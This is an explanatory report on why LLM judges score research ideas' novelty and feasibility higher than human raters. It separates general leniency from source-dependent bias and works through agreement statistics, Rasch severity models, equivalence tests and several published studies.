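# Why LLM judges score novelty and feasibility higher than human raters, and how to test whether the judge is the cause

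## What does it mean to say that an LLM judge scores too high?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score or compare work in place of human raters or alongside them. Researchers and companies use LLM judges mostly on open-ended work, such as research ideas, project plans and product concepts, where no program can check the answer and experts are slow and costly. To compare research ideas from people with ideas from a language model, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid experts $25 for each of 298 reviews and gave them a week to finish. By contrast, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, working alone, collected more than 110,000 responses from twelve LLM judges on student essays.

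LLM judges often score novelty and feasibility higher than human raters do. Saying that "the judge scores too high" is ambiguous, because the judge may be lenient with everything, or it may give higher scores to machine-written text or to some feature particular to one method's outputs. A method here is the procedure, system or author that produced the outputs. These possibilities call for different corrections, so we need a notation that distinguishes them.

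### What goes into the judge and what comes out

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the output to score and the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. The model returns a number, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes this general form. The criteria are usually written as a rubric, which describes what each point on the scale means.

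*More Than Can Be Said* (2026), a study of systems that turn vague hunches into research proposals, includes a typical judge prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is a "tough but fair paper reviewer", then gives five rubric lines each for novelty, feasibility and impact, followed by the proposal. The model must reply with a whole number from 1 to 5 for each quality and a reason of at most three sentences.

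In absolute judging, the model scores one output at a time on a scale. In pairwise judging, it reads two outputs and picks the better one. A pairwise choice can't show whether a judge scores everything too high. If a judge would add 0.9 points to every proposal, the addition cancels, and the judge picks the same winner as it would without it. But a bonus for only one kind of text does not cancel when the two outputs come from different sources.

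LLM judges also tend to do better at choosing than at scoring. Si and colleagues tested both on 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The 2024 models predicted review scores poorly, but when given one accepted and one rejected paper, the best model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and tested three LLM judges on 5,000 pairs of those ratings. When the researchers derived the judges' preferences from separate scores, the judges matched the scientists on novelty in 30–43% of pairs, which is below chance, partly because the scores were often nearly identical. Direct comparison raised the figure to 53–61%, but the choices still changed when the researchers reworded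 the question in a logically equivalent way.

### Novelty and feasibility

Novelty concerns how an idea differs from existing work, and feasibility concerns whether someone could carry out its steps. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly these definitions. The rubric in *More Than Can Be Said*, condensed here, assigns points for each as follows.

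| Score | Novelty | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everything important in it already exists | A fundamental obstacle rules it out |
| 2 | A small variant of earlier work | Major difficulties, or many untested assumptions |
| 3 | Known ideas in a new combination or setting | Mostly workable after moderate engineering |
| 4 | Contains an aspect that earlier work lacks | Workable with minor extensions |
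| 5 | Opens a new line of research | No obvious obstacles |

The novelty column is close to a standard, and Schopf and Färber (2026) use nearly the same five steps in *Is this Idea Novel?*. Definitions of feasibility vary much more. The rubric in the table leaves out budget and computing power. Si and colleagues asked whether a typical computer science PhD student could execute the idea in one to two months with limited hardware. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that generate research ideas, sets a budget of four A100 graphics processors, 200 hours of computing on them, $200 of credit for paid models, eight weeks and 40 hours of human annotation. Bao and colleagues asked whether one could design a concrete experiment to test the hypothesis.

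So a plan that needs a thousand processors but no new technique could score 5 out of 5 on the rubric in the table and 3 out of 10 on Si and colleagues' form, even if the raters agreed about the plan. Novelty has a milder version of the same problem. Bao and colleagues meant new relative to the background text the model had received, while Si and colleagues meant new relative to everything online before July 2024. A difference between a judge and a human panel is evidence of bias only if both used the same definition.

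Neither novelty nor feasibility has a known correct score. Zhang and colleagues point out that evaluators score research ideas before the proposed experiments have produced results. Someone might later test an idea's feasibility by trying it, but a failed attempt may reflect the people who made it. To establish novelty, a rater would have to know all the earlier work and decide how large a difference has to be to count. Schopf and Färber note that novelty judgments depend on a person's knowledge, intuition and familiarity with the literature, and their data support this. Of 6,410 conference submissions that reviewers had scored for technical and empirical novelty, only 3,535 remained after they dropped those with scores more than one point apart, within or across the two questions. Bao and colleagues found that independent conference reviewers' overall scores agreed on which of two submissions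 was better only 61% of the time. They also argue that novelty and feasibility are not fixed features of a hypothesis, because what a field counts as new or doable keeps changing.

Researchers use a panel of people instead of an answer key. In the standard procedure for creative work, the Consensual Assessment Technique, experts rate each piece independently and without set criteria, and the consensus of their ratings serves as the score (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025, *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*). Panels for research ideas more often use a written rubric, so the LLM judge can be given the same wording.

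### The parts of a score

Any score mixes the merit of the work with the habits of whoever gave it. For a rater r and an output o that came from source k:

```
score(r, o) = q(o) + b(r) + d(r, k) + e
```

Here q is the output's quality on the scale in use, and b is the rater's general shift, the amount by which this rater marks everything up or down. The term d is a further shift that the rater applies only to outputs from source k. The noise term, e, covers differences that would appear if the same rater scored the same output again, along with anything peculiar to the individual case.

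Nobody knows q, so nobody can read b or d off one rater's scores. But if a judge J and a human panel H score the same output, q drops out of the difference:

```
judge − human = [b(J) − b(H)] + [d(J, k) − d(H, k)] + noise
```

The left side is the judge–human gap, with its sign kept. It locates the judge relative to the people and leaves open which of them is off. The terms used from here on refer to parts of this equation:

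- Positive scoring bias: the gap is above zero on average over many outputs. This describes the total and implies nothing about the cause.
- Judge-intrinsic bias: the b part, a shift that the judge shows whatever method produced the outputs.
- Source-dependent bias: the d part, a shift that appears for outputs from some sources and not for others. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or related models' outputs above their quality, is a special case.

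Separating b from d requires a baseline. We can conveniently set d to zero for one comparison source, such as proposals written by people, so that d measures the additional gap between judge and human scores for other sources. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge scored texts that participants had produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and texts produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. If the Claude texts are the comparison, b is 0.15 and d for the GPT texts is 0.18, although a difference of that size could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

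With only one source in the data, b and d can't be separated, because every gap contains the same sum of the two. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) has a less obvious version of this problem. Five LLM judges scored assessments of merchants' financial risk on average 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts, and the gap was positive in 23 of 25 evaluation pairs. Because language models wrote all the assessments, either plain leniency or a bonus for machine-written text in general would produce this pattern.

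An average gap of zero also does not rule out bias that depends on the source being scored. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of counselling chatbots, the judge's scores differed from one human rater's by an average of only −0.022, but the judge scored one chatbot 0.17 points lower than the rater did and two others slightly higher.

Researchers in educational testing have modelled b for decades under the name severity: how strict a rater is once one has allowed for the quality of the work. (Leniency is low severity.) Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries in this form:

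```
log( P(c+1) / P(c) ) = θ − ρ − δ − τ
```

The left side is the log-odds that a summary receives a given category rather than the one below it. θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of scoring high on the dimension, and τ the height of the step between the two categories. Severity enters with a minus sign, so a large ρ corresponds to a low b. The formula has no term for d, so fitting it to outputs from a single source gives one severity figure for the judge that may contain both kinds of bias.

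Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) do include such a term in *Play Favorites*. They predict an LLM judge's score from the human score for the same text, the judge's general shift, and a bonus for texts written by the judge itself or a related model. In their simulated example, the judge's score is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote the text. Two texts that humans score at 0.5 then receive 0.65 if the judge wrote the text and 0.40 if another model did. They set it up this way because earlier studies had compared a judge's scores for its own texts with human scores and attributed the excess to self-preference, although a judge that is lenient with everyone would show the same excess. The simple sum leaves out the multiplier. If the multiplier is below 1, the judge's shift differs between weak and strong outputs even when they all come from one source.

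Some common checks miss b. Correlation with human scores is one, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's audit correlated with human scores about equally well on a set of Portuguese essays (0.47 to 0.56), but their severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging many runs of the same judge reduces e but not b or d. A panel of LLM judges is also not enough. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measures each judge's offset from the panel's mean, and notes that any bias the whole panel shares becomes part of the estimate of quality.

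### The strict and the loose sense of "intrinsic"

People use "intrinsic to the judge" in two ways. In the strict sense, it means that the judge shifts every score by the same amount, b. In the loose sense, it means that the judge causes the shift, whatever triggers it.

Suppose a judge gives extra credit for confident technical vocabulary, which human raters reading the same proposals may not do. Proposals from an idea generator that uses a lot of this vocabulary will get the extra credit, while those from a terser generator will not. This bias is intrinsic in the loose sense because the reaction belongs to the judge, but it is source-dependent in the strict sense because the generator's writing triggers it. If the gap disappears when the proposals come from another generator, that result refutes a judge-intrinsic bias in the strict sense but is what we would expect from one in the loose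 sense. From here on, this report uses "judge-intrinsic" only in the strict sense.

Even the strict sense must allow for a constant leniency to look smaller near the top of a scale. A judge cannot add 0.9 to a proposal that humans rate 4.8 out of 5. This is one reason the Rasch model puts severity on a log-odds scale, which has no upper limit.

### A generator at 4.3

In a made-up example, a team reports that an LLM judge gives its new idea generator 4.3 out of 5 for novelty and an older generator 3.9. A human panel using the same rubric gives the new generator's ideas 3.4, but the older generator has no human scores. The judge therefore scores the new generator 0.9 higher than the panel does, and what this gap implies about the comparison between the two generators depends on how the 0.9 divides. Below, d is zero for the older generator.

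| General shift (b) | Extra for the new generator (d) | Expected human score, older generator | New generator against older |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.0 | Ahead by 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | Level |
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | Behind by 0.5 |

All the rows fit the available numbers. If the top row is true, subtracting 0.9 from every score the judge gives would be the right correction. If the bottom row is true, it would be a mistake, because it would lower the older generator's scores, which the judge had not inflated. Human scores for the older generator's ideas would show which row is true, up to noise.

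In *AlphaIdeaBench*, the LLM judge gives the best of eight idea generators an average of 4.31 out of 5 across twelve dimensions. Zhou and colleagues checked the four novelty dimensions against scores derived from peer reviews of conference papers. The other eight, including everything under feasibility, have no human reference, so nobody can compute the gap between the judge's scores and human scores for them. An equal shift in all eight generators' scores would not change their order, but a shift specific to the winner's way of writing proposals might, because the winner finished only narrowly ahead.

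## How is the gap between judge and human scores measured?

Researchers average the judge–human gap over a set of outputs, usually taking the panel's mean as the human score. If D is the difference for one output and n the number of outputs:

```
mean gap       = (sum of D) / n
standard error = SD(D) / √n
```

SD(D) is the standard deviation of the differences. The standard error measures how much the mean gap would typically change if the researchers drew another set of outputs of the same kind. With many outputs, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean gap.

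Suppose humans score six ideas 2, 3, 3, 4, 2, 4 for novelty, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge scores them 3, 4, 4, 5, 3, 5. The judge scores each idea one point higher, so the mean gap is +1. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, the same as if the judge had copied the human scores, so it can't reveal the gap.

Real scores are noisier. If the judge gives the third idea 3 instead of 4 and the fifth idea 4 instead of 3, the mean gap is still +1, but the differences now range from 0 to 2. Their standard deviation is 0.63 and the standard error is 0.26. With so few ideas, the multiplier for the 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 2, so the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.66. If we treated the scores as two unrelated samples instead of pairs, the standard error would be 0.52, because differences in quality between the ideas would count as noise.

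To compare gaps on a 5-point and a 10-point scale, researchers often standardise the gap by dividing it by a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation of the human scores (0.89 here) gives 1.12, so the judge's shift is a little larger than the typical spread between ideas. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences gives 1.58, which measures how consistently the judge scores higher. This second version is infinite for the original six pairs because their differences don't vary. Both versions depend on which ideas are in the sample, so the raw gap and its scale should appear next to them.

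### What the usual agreement statistics show and hide

Many validation studies don't report a signed gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, compares studies using three widely reported statistics: the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation. None of these shows whether the judge or the human raters scored higher. The common statistics for the original six ideas are as follows.

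| Statistic | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.62 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.57 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.18 |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.29 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 |
| Mean gap | +1 |

The mean absolute difference averages the sizes of the differences between judge and human scores, ignoring their signs. It detects a constant shift that correlation misses, which is why *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports both. But it can't distinguish a judge that scores every idea one point too high from one that scores half the ideas one point too high and the other half one point too low. Both would get 1, even though the second judge's mean gap is zero.

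The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. In the version for absolute agreement, a constant shift between raters counts against them:

```
absolute agreement = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(raters) + V(residual)]
consistency        = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(residual)]
```

In the example, V(outputs) is 0.8, V(raters) is 0.5 and V(residual) is 0, so absolute agreement is 0.62 and consistency is 1. A lenient judge can therefore look perfect if only consistency is reported. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses absolute agreement for the human graders but consistency for the models, because a constant offset is easy to correct. That is reasonable for ranking students if the offset is measured separately, as it is in that study. Absolute agreement is also hard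 to interpret as a measure of bias, because it depends on how much the outputs vary. If the standard deviation of the ideas' quality were twice as large, the same one-point shift would give 0.86 instead of 0.62.

Weighted kappa compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if one rater's scores were shuffled among the outputs. Quadratic weights count a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement, linear weights count it twice as much, and unweighted kappa counts all disagreements equally. The judge in the example never gives the same score as the humans, so its unweighted kappa is negative even though it ranks the ideas in the same order as they do. A kappa on a five-point scale is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless the weighting is reported.

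Some judges give only yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an idea is novel. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that five popular coefficients, including Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, are equal for such verdicts, so reporting several of them adds no evidence beyond reporting one. Cohen's kappa is lower than these coefficients when the judge approves more or fewer items than the humans do, but the difference can be tiny. In their worked example, the humans approve 50 items out of 100 and the judge approves 60, which gives a kappa of 0.400 and a correlation of 0.408. Both values would stay the same if the two approval counts were swapped. The judge's approval rate minus the humans', here +10 percentage points, gives both the size and the direction of the gap.

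High correlation can hide a shift in scores in real data too. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compares candidate LLM judges. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.895, but DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.122 lower on average. DeepSeek v3.2 and DeepSeek R1 had a lower correlation, 0.820, but their average scores differed by only 0.004. Comparing a statistic based on absolute scores with a rank correlation helps distinguish a shift from disagreement about which outputs are better. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judge models agreed poorly on some criteria by both kinds of statistic, so a difference in leniency could not explain the disagreement.

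### Gaps that change along the scale

A mean gap of +1 may describe a judge that adds a point to everything, or a judge that scores weak ideas far too high and strong ones about right. The second pattern appears when a judge compresses its scores into a narrow band. Suppose the judge's score is always 2.8 plus 0.4 times the human score:

| Human score | Judge's score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 | +2.2 |
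| 2 | 3.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 4.8 | −0.2 |

The mean gap now depends on which ideas are in the sample, so it differs between methods of different quality. If humans give one generator's ideas 2 on average and another's 4, the gaps are +1.6 and +0.4. The judge applies the same rule to both generators, but the difference between the gaps can look like source-dependent bias.

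A Bland–Altman plot shows such patterns by plotting the judge score minus the human score against the mean of the two. A constant shift appears as a flat band above zero, and compression as a band that slopes downwards. Plotting the difference against the human score alone would be a mistake, because an idea that the panel happened to underrate has both a low human score and a large gap. In the noisier version of the six-idea example, the gap has a slope of −0.25 against the human score and zero against the mean.

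The slope against the mean is zero when the two sets of scores have equal variance. A downward slope isn't proof of compression, because a single erratic human rater would also have more spread-out scores than a steady judge. Averaging over more human raters reduces this problem.

Ceiling effects also distort the gap. If humans give three ideas 4, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale and the judge's leniency is worth one point, the judge can only give 5, 5 and 5. The measured gap is then 0.33, and the difference between the weakest idea and the others disappears. Ceiling effects can also make agreement statistics undefined or misleading. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave the top score to every legal issue on one dimension, which left correlation and kappa undefined. When nearly all scores fall in one category, kappa can be near zero or negative despite almost perfect raw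 agreement, because the agreement expected by chance is also almost perfect. Reporting the share of top scores from the judge and from the humans shows readers whether the scale had room for a gap.

### Severity on a log-odds scale

The many-facet Rasch model avoids the ceiling, because log-odds have no upper limit. In words, its formula is:

```
log-odds of the higher score = quality − severity − item difficulty − threshold
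```

Here the item is the question the rater answers, such as how novel the idea is, and the threshold applies to the step between two neighbouring scores.

If an idea has quality 0, the question has difficulty 0, and the threshold between scores 3 and 4 is 0.7, then a human with severity 0 has log-odds of −0.7 of giving a 4 rather than a 3. The human therefore gives a 4 about half as often as a 3. For a judge with severity −1, the log-odds are 0 − (−1) − 0 − 0.7 = +0.3, so the judge gives a 4 about 1.35 times as often as a 3. The unit on this scale is called a logit, and each increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

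Repeating this calculation for every step gives the probability of each score. If the four thresholds are −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2, the human's expected score for this idea is 3.0 and the judge's is 3.7. For a much better idea, with quality 3, the expected scores are 4.7 and 4.9. The judge is equally lenient in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 points because scores can't go above 5.

Software estimates all four terms at once by finding the values that best fit the ratings. This works only if the raters are linked, either directly by scoring some of the same outputs or indirectly through a chain of raters who do. Otherwise, a lenient rater who scored poor outputs looks the same as a severe rater who scored good ones. The analyst also has to fix a zero point, because adding one logit to every output's quality and every rater's severity leaves the formula's result unchanged.

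*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits the model to human and LLM ratings of news summaries separately, so the two sets of severities have no common zero point and can't show whether the LLMs were more lenient. The paper instead compares which cases remain hard to score after the model has accounted for quality, severity, difficulty and thresholds. It measures this leftover error for each summary and dimension as the average distance between the actual ratings and the ones the fitted model predicts. Across 17 open-weight judges, the quality estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.37, but the leftover error correlated at only 0.09. With expert raters and the larger judges alone, the figures were 0.69 and 0.09. Each case had eight or fewer human ratings, so the estimates of human leftover error are noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Still, the result suggests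 that subtracting a judge's leniency would not make its individual errors resemble human ones.

### Nine LLMs on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) put LLM and human raters on one scale. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten survey items, ranging from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. From these ratings, they estimated a hatefulness score for each comment and a difficulty for each item. Nine LLMs then answered the same survey for 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. Sachdeva and Boudol held the comment scores and item difficulties at their human values and estimated only the LLMs' severities and thresholds from the LLMs' answers.

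All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe. A rater at −1.27 has about 3.6 times the odds of choosing the next category up as a rater at zero with the same thresholds.

Higher categories in this survey mean more hateful, so a model with low severity flags comments more readily, which we would normally call strict. For novelty scores, low severity would mean generosity. The study therefore doesn't show that LLMs are generous raters. Their low severity could mean that they drift towards the upper end of whatever scale they use, but the results for separate items count against a uniform drift. All nine models applied the overall hate speech label even more readily than their general severity predicted, and they were mostly more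 reluctant on the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training makes models apply the hate speech label broadly. If severity varies this much between questions about one comment, a judge's leniency on novelty is a poor guide to its leniency on feasibility.

The analysis also included a term for the group that a comment targeted. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's severity toward that group differed significantly from its general severity. All nine models, for example, flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. A similar term for the method that produced each output would capture bias that depends on the method.

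The thresholds should rise along the scale, since "strongly agree" should require more hatefulness than "agree". On the three most extreme items the LLMs' thresholds were out of order, which means that some middle categories were never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. Agreement statistics did not show this problem, because raters can agree with one another when they all skip the same part of the scale. The LLMs agreed well on the violence item, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another agreement coefficient, which corrects for chance) of 0.758.

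### Comparing judges on equal terms

If two LLM judges score the same outputs and researchers compare both with the same human panel, the human score cancels when they subtract one judge-human gap from the other. The comparison therefore shows which judge is more lenient, even if the panel is too harsh. If the panels are different, the whole difference may come from one panel being harsher than the other. The rubric must also be the same, or the judges may be scoring different qualities.

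Judge–human correlations should also be compared with human–human correlations that average over the same number of raters. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, the mean of three judges correlated with the mean of three human annotators at 0.78, while individual annotators correlated with each other at about 0.71. The paper treats this as showing that judges agree with humans at least as well as humans agree with each other. But averaging removes noise, which raises the correlation. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, two panels of three such annotators should correlate at about 0.88, higher than the 0.78 between judges and humans. *M-GATE* also reports the signed difference between judge and human scores, which many studies omit.

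Averaging human scores can hide how much the raters differ. If three raters give an idea 2, 2 and 5, the mean is 3 and the median is 2, so the gap between judge and human scores changes by a whole point depending on which is used. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judge with each of five experts as well as with their combined labels. The kappas for individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, so the agreement did not depend on one lenient expert. A similar check for the score gap is to compute each human's mean difference from the rest of the panel. A judge that scores 0.4 points above the human average is unremarkable if individual panellists range from 0.5 below to 0.5 above.

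Repeated ratings can easily make a gap look more certain than it is. A judge that scores 50 ideas ten times each produces 500 differences from only 50 ideas. If the gap varies between ideas with a standard deviation of 1 and hardly varies between runs, the correct standard error is 0.14, but treating the 500 differences as independent gives 0.045. Researchers can average the runs for each idea before calculating the standard error, or use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole ideas with all their ratings and recomputes the gap. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend bootstrapping by item for rubrics with several criteria, since one misreading of a text can affect every criterion. Neither method accounts for the choice of human raters, and with a panel of only two or three, a different panel might move the gap by more than the confidence interval suggests.

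How researchers choose which outputs to compare can create a gap by itself. Teams often ask people to check only the ideas that the judge scored highest. High scores are partly luck, so even an unbiased judge would on average score those ideas higher than the human raters do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines a related problem that arises when researchers group items by how much the human raters disagreed, then compare judge and human agreement within each group. This grouping lowers the measured human agreement, and the study finds that it can give even a human in the judge's role an apparent advantage.

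A random sample avoids both problems. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) instead picked subsets on which the judge agreed with other models about as much as it did on the full set. This estimated agreement statistics with 18.7% less error than random sampling. But they accepted some bias to reduce variance, and the four kinds of statistics they tested did not include the mean gap.

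### Testing for equivalence with experts

If the gap doesn't differ significantly from zero, the sample may simply have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the gap is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as one point, and the judge passes only if the data rule out both a mean gap above +1 and one below −1.

*AI Judges in Design*, an MIT-led study by Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, revised in August 2026, applied this test and eight others to models that rate design sketches. Two experts and three trained novices had rated 934 sketches of milk frothers from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The five judges were OpenAI models that can read images. One received only the sketch. The other four received written descriptions of nine example designs with their expert ratings, then a description of the new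 design. Three of those four also saw the new sketch. The table shows some of the creativity results from one run, over roughly 875 sketches. The gap is the rater's score minus Expert 1's.

| Rater | Mean gap | Rank correlation | Equivalent within ±1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Novice 1 | +0.88 | −0.02 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, no examples | +1.88 | 0.11 | No |
| GPT-4o, text examples, no sketch | +1.02 | 0.14 | No |
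| o1, text examples and sketch | +0.91 | 0.20 | Yes |
| o3, text examples and sketch | +0.57 | 0.16 | Yes |

The o1 judge passed the equivalence test although it scored creativity almost a full point above the expert on a six-point scale. With so many sketches, the standard error is only about 0.05, so the data could just rule out a gap of 1 point. The o3 judge's gap of 0.57 is clearly different from zero but still counts as "equivalent" because it falls within the test's margin. The novice also passed, with ratings that had no relation to the expert's, because the test compares only average scores.

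Edwards and colleagues chose the margin because the two experts' ratings of the same sketch differed by 1.08 points on average across the measures. That figure is a mean absolute difference, so it includes disagreements in both directions, which cancel when ratings are averaged over many sketches. The experts' average creativity ratings differed by only 0.20. A margin of 0.2 or 0.3 would suit a test of mean bias better. The o3 judge would fail that test on creativity against either expert, since its ratings also averaged 0.36 points above Expert 2's.

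In most of the other tests, a judge counted as expert-level if its agreement with an expert was no more than 20% worse than the experts' agreement with each other. This standard is easiest to meet where the experts agree least. For creativity, the experts' weighted kappa was 0.24, and o3 passed seven of nine tests against Expert 2. For usefulness, where the experts agreed most, o3 passed fewer than two on average.

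The direction of the gap also varied by measure. The o3 judge scored the milk frother sketches higher than both experts did for creativity and usefulness, but lower for uniqueness, the measure closest to novelty. For a second set of sketches, of smartphone holders, the study's text says that o3 rated uniqueness higher than Expert 1 did. But if the differences in its table are expert minus judge, o3 rated uniqueness 1.19 points lower.

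## How far above human raters do LLM judges score novelty?

LLM judges and experts can disagree about novelty so strongly that they rank two sources in opposite orders. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found this in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* using RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Each paper was in the most cited tenth of its subfield and had appeared at a conference or in a journal. A language model reconstructed these questions, called reference questions, from each paper's contributions and the gaps it addressed in earlier work. Human checkers looked at 50 of them and agreed in every case that the paper addressed the question.

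Six language models read the earlier work behind each reference question and wrote five new questions each. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. The judges first scored each question alone, then scored the reference question together with one model's five questions.

When the judges scored each question on its own, Gemini's average originality score was 1.90 for the reference questions and 2.67 for the best of GPT-5.5's five questions. DeepSeek's averages were 2.17 and 2.91. When the judges saw the questions side by side, they more often scored at least one GPT-5.5 question above the reference for non-obviousness. Gemini did so in 79% of cases, up from 45%, and DeepSeek in 53%, up from 43%.

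This comparison favours the generated questions because it sets the best of five against a single reference. If all six questions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, a generated question would score highest five times in six (83%), assuming no ties. Most of Gemini's 79% could therefore come from the number of attempts. The judges also didn't favour every generator. When Gemini compared the questions side by side, the best of five from Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, beat the reference for non-obviousness in 39.5% of cases and lost in 39.6%. Since even the best of five won only about as often as it lost, a typical Qwen question probably did worse than the reference.

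### What the experts chose

The evidence of bias comes from comparing the judges with people. Sinhahajari and colleagues gave two experts 50 pairs of questions, each containing a reference question and the best of five questions from GPT-5.5, without revealing the sources. The experts chose the less obvious question in each pair, using the same rubric as the judges.

| Evaluator | Chose GPT-5.5 | Chose the reference | Tie |
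| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Expert 1 and Gemini have about equally strong preferences in opposite directions. Expert 2's preference is much weaker, and the 28 to 19 split could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24).

The two experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, but with the judges on only 22–40%. Most of this difference comes from how often each evaluator preferred each source overall, as shown by the totals in the table. If we shuffled each evaluator's choices at random among the 50 pairs, the experts would still agree with each other 49% of the time and with the judges 19–36% of the time. Beyond these overall preferences, the evaluators barely agreed about individual pairs, whether they were people or models.

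General leniency cancels out in a pairwise choice, so this pattern points to a bias that depends on the source of the question, at least relative to these two experts. The size of the bias in points can't be measured here because the experts chose winners instead of giving scores. The bias also can't be a simple preference for machine-written prose, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had worded the reference questions too. Self-preference would have pushed Gemini towards the references, but it chose them only four times.

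The way the pairs were made may explain part of the reversal. If the judges' own scores were used to pick the best of five GPT-5.5 questions, luck would have inflated the winner's score without affecting the experts' judgments. That could explain why the judges liked the selected questions, but not why Expert 1 rejected them 39 to 7.

### The narrowness test

The experts said that many generated questions copied the form of a research gap but stayed too close to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure this closeness with embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. On both embedding models they tried, the reference questions were more similar to the background papers than the generated questions were, the opposite of what the experts had described. A question can share much of its vocabulary with earlier work and still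 open a broad line of research, while a small tweak to one paper's method can introduce new vocabulary.

They then asked the same two judges to score narrowness directly, on two scales from 0 to 3 where lower is better. Source-boundedness is how much a question depends on one background paper, dataset, metric or ablation (an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributed). Diagnostic framing is whether the question mainly asks for an analysis of failures instead of opening a new direction.

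When the judges scored questions alone, only source-boundedness separated the two groups. GPT-5.5's questions were more source-bound, averaging 1.17 against 0.47 for the references, even though the analysis used the least source-bound of its five questions each time. This selection favored the generated questions, as it had on novelty. The two judges could therefore detect the weakness that the experts described, but their novelty scores didn't reflect it.

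On the 50 pairs that the experts had seen, Gemini rated the reference as less source-bound in 41 and DeepSeek in 45. These verdicts matched Expert 1's choices on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of pairs, which Sinhahajari and colleagues take as strong alignment. But a rule that always picked the reference would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of pairs. For Expert 2, the verdicts matched in 46% and 50% of pairs, and the same rule would have matched in 56%. The verdicts reproduce the experts' overall preference for the references but don't predict which pairs were exceptions, so they are weak evidence that the experts preferred the references because they were less source-bound.

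In a second experiment, the researchers removed constraining instructions from the question-generation prompt and ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions became broader, and Gemini scored them as less novel. By its own scoring, source-boundedness fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as the references. Originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90 and non-obviousness from 1.81 to 1.46, both close to the references' scores. One explanation is that the judge treats specific detail as a sign of novelty. A very specific question is unlikely to have been asked before, but often because nobody had a reason to ask it.

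The experts still preferred the references over the broader questions, by 31 to 12 and 28 to 18. Narrowness therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although both judges rated the generated question as more source-bound in most pairs that weren't ties.

### Short stories on a five-point scale

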